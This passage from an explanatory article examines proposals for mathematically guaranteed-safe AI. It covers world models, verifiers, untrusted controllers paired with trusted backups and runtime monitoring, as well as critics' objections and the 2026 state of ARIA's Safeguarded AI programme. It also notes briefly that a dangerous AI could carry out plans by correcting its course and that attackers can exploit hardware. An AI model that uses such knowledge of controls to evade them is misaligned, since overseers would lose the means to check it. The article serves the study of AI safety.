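The last question has a satisfactory answer for the controller in the claim, because the calibration runs used the same one. A different controller would need new runs. Its bound might also be larger, because Geng and colleagues trained the image network partly to preserve the original controller's actions.

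Two claims remain proved. From a random start, the simulated cart-pole has at least a 95% chance of staying within 0.093 of the trajectory computed with generated images for all 20 steps. If it starts in a proved cell and stays within that distance, its pole is within 12 degrees of upright at step 20. These results establish nothing about the tilt at earlier steps or at step 21.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

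Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for AI systems far more capable than a cart-pole controller. They rank the options for each part of their proposal (the world model, the safety specification and the verifier) by how much safety each would provide. The levels for world models run from 0 (no model) to 5 (the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed), and those for verifiers run from 0 to 10.

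A neural dynamics model is a level 1 world model because it is a trained black-box simulator. A reachability proof about it counts as level 9 verification, since it gives a sound bound on the chance of failure in the model. The combination therefore applies one of the strongest kinds of verifier to one of the weakest kinds of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to move up to models that human experts have fully audited, or even to models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. Their examples of future uses include translating computer code, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stabilising the climate.

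Two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, think adequate models are out of reach for the threats that matter most. Dickson argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and that any symbolic description of a physical system is rough. For example, engineers used formal tools to check the Perseverance Mars lander's software, but not to prove anything about the landing. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body over years. A leading 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even if a simulator could model a whole body for years, he argues, nobody could measure a body precisely enough to set the initial conditions. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

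Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the group drafted its paper, finds laughable the idea that anyone could build a sound over-approximation tight enough to prove something useful. He also objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He has asked for a working demonstration.

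Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, replies that a world model has to be sound, which is much easier than being exact. For example, if a model correctly predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof can rely on that limit even though the model doesn't predict the exact temperature. She also replies that a guarantee over a short period is still useful if the system must pass a new check before it continues.

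She does not recommend the approach for chatbots, chaotic systems or problems that depend on what individual people do, and she sees better prospects in electricity grids and supply chains. She accepts much of Dickson's argument, but not his conclusion that safety researchers should look elsewhere.

### What over-approximation costs

Ammann is right about soundness, and enlarging every reachable set by ε is a simple case of the over-approximation she describes. But the more behavior a model permits, the less a verifier can prove with it. The most conservative model, in which any state can follow any other, is sound, but a verifier using it has to reject every action, including doing nothing.

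Even with quite ordinary models, every plan and every fallback can fail verification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing human behavior as a set of possibilities without probabilities, and requiring a proof that covers all of them. Suppose an automated car meets another car on a two-lane road, each travelling at 25 m/s, with 2 m between their paths. If the model lets the other driver swerve at 5 m/s², the other car can cross the gap in 0.9 seconds, while the two cars get 45 m closer. The automated car cannot rule out a collision by braking, or even by parking on the verge, since the other driver can steer there too.

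An engineer can make the proof succeed by assuming that the other driver stays in lane. The model is then useful but no longer a sound over-approximation, because some drivers leave their lane.

Ammann's answer to the DNA example has similar drawbacks. She proposes checking each protein that a virus can make against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone, so the verifier doesn't need the full simulation of a body that Dickson demands. She accepts that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies. The idea is clever, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses a gene-editing tool to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. The predictions of which proteins interact would also come from a model with errors, so the verifier would still need a bound on those errors.

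### What a short horizon leaves out

For short horizons, Ammann describes pairing a capable but untrusted controller, which runs the system, with a simpler backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system after the next few steps, and Ammann says looking two steps ahead can be enough.

This is another form of the fallback from the previous section, so someone must have worked out in advance which states the backup can recover from. The short proof relies entirely on that result for everything after its last step.

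When harm is delayed, correct short-term safety proofs may not give a warning early enough to prevent it. Suppose an action causes one case of an infection, and the number of cases doubles every five days. Each week, a verifier checks that there will be fewer than 1,000 cases throughout the coming week. The first seven checks pass, each with a correct proof. The check first fails on day 49, when there are 891 cases and withdrawing the original action no longer stops the spread.

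The verifier would have needed a horizon of 50 days to reject the action on day 0. Over that time the number of cases grows about a thousandfold, and so does any error in the starting number. If it is unclear whether the action causes no cases or one, the prediction for day 50 ranges from zero to about a thousand. A sound verifier would then reject the action, but it would also reject every harmless action with the same uncertainty.

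### Where each argument is weak

The critics' case is weakest for stable engineered systems with frequent measurements. Suppose a data centre's cooling system shrinks any temperature difference by 2% per minute, and a model of it adds an error of at most 0.01 °C per minute. Starting from a correct reading, the prediction error never exceeds 0.01/0.02, or 0.5 °C. If a verifier proves that the predicted temperature stays at least 1 °C below the limit, the real temperature also stays below the limit for as long as the error bound holds. The starting reading doesn't have to be precise, because an initial error of 3 °C shrinks to 0.4 °C within 100 minutes, and a thermometer would reveal it long before that.

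Monitoring a system while it runs can reveal that the error bound behind a guarantee has failed. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring would be pointless if the designers really had a guarantee, which underrates this use. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring to catch such failures, together with a trustworthy backup, since switching off the controller of a moving car would itself be dangerous.

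Dickson's point about starting data is much stronger for chaotic systems, where a tenfold better measurement adds only a few steps to the horizon. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world may be too chaotic to model, one of which is that the model can include its own uncertainty. This keeps the proof sound but has the drawback described above.

A dangerous AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably even if accurate world models were impossible, contrary to another argument. An agent can succeed by correcting its course, without predicting far ahead. In the previous section, a controller kept an unstable system within fixed limits forever, although the rollout of the same model was reliable for only 25 steps. An attacker also needs only one working plan, while a safety proof has to cover every starting state and permitted disturbance.

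The remaining answer is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because the six questions can be asked only about assumptions that someone has written down, but those assumptions can still be false.

Ammann's reply is weakest for social and biological consequences. ε, L and τ all measure distances between states, so they require a list of state variables and a norm. Engineers agree on the four state variables for a cart-pole, but researchers have no agreed list for a chatbot's effect on public trust or a new organism's effect on a forest. They cannot check that a model includes everything that matters, and a single omission can invalidate a proof, as with the insulin still active in a patient's body.

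"Off by at most ε" has no meaning without a norm. In engineering, choosing the norm is mostly a technical matter, because the safety limit is a physical quantity, such as the position of the end of a rail, and the verifier can convert any error bound into metres. No single physical quantity defines social and ecological limits. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that stabilises the climate "without compromising the health of the ecosystem". A plan might reduce the number of species in a region by a tenth and increase total biomass by a fifth. Whether it stays within tolerance depends on which of the two counts as health, which a proof cannot determine.

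### Safeguarded AI and verifiable world models in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, supports work on this proposal through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million in funding according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. He is now its technical adviser, and Ammann has succeeded him as director.

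The programme originally set out to show AI systems controlling physical processes under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. AI was improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without that team's work. In May 2026, Ammann published a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. It moves the £18 million set aside for the team to general tools for modelling and proof, which will be applied first in cybersecurity.

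ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but the first-round projects continue. The team for one project, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and begun working with industrial partners.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and is not conceding that the critics were right, but the changes postpone the demonstration that would test the critics' main objection. In software verification, the program is the transition rule, so the verifier knows f exactly as long as the hardware works as specified. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, such as the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can make software secure,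 but not much evidence about learned models of physical systems, for which f is unknown. Even for software, ε is not always zero. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

The revised plan is more cautious about science and society than the original proposal. For models of epidemics, the climate or the economy, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. This is realistic, but a consistent model can still be wrong, and a consistency check does not bound ε. She also leaves open what levels of risk are acceptable and says the people affected should help decide. This is a more general form of the problem of choosing a tolerance for the ecosystem. She now considers early international agreement to require such checks for powerful AI less likely.

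According to ARIA, the programme's theory teams still aim to soundly over-approximate a wide range of applications, but Dalrymple has become less confident about the timing. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports that he told *The Guardian* a full guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time. He called technical work to control and limit the harms the most realistic course for now.

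Research on verifiable world models is moving towards error bounds that change as the system learns. Delgrange writes that current estimates of a world model's error are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored state space. He proposes updating them while the agent operates and using them to decide how far ahead it may plan. This agrees with the horizon formula, in which a larger ε allows fewer steps. So far the proposal is a research agenda without experiments. Also, an estimate based on visited states can't bound the error in unvisited ones. In the warehouse, the verifier could reject the shortcut until there is enough data about it. The robot can't collect that data without taking the shortcut, so someone would have to record the forklift traffic another way, such as with a fixed camera.
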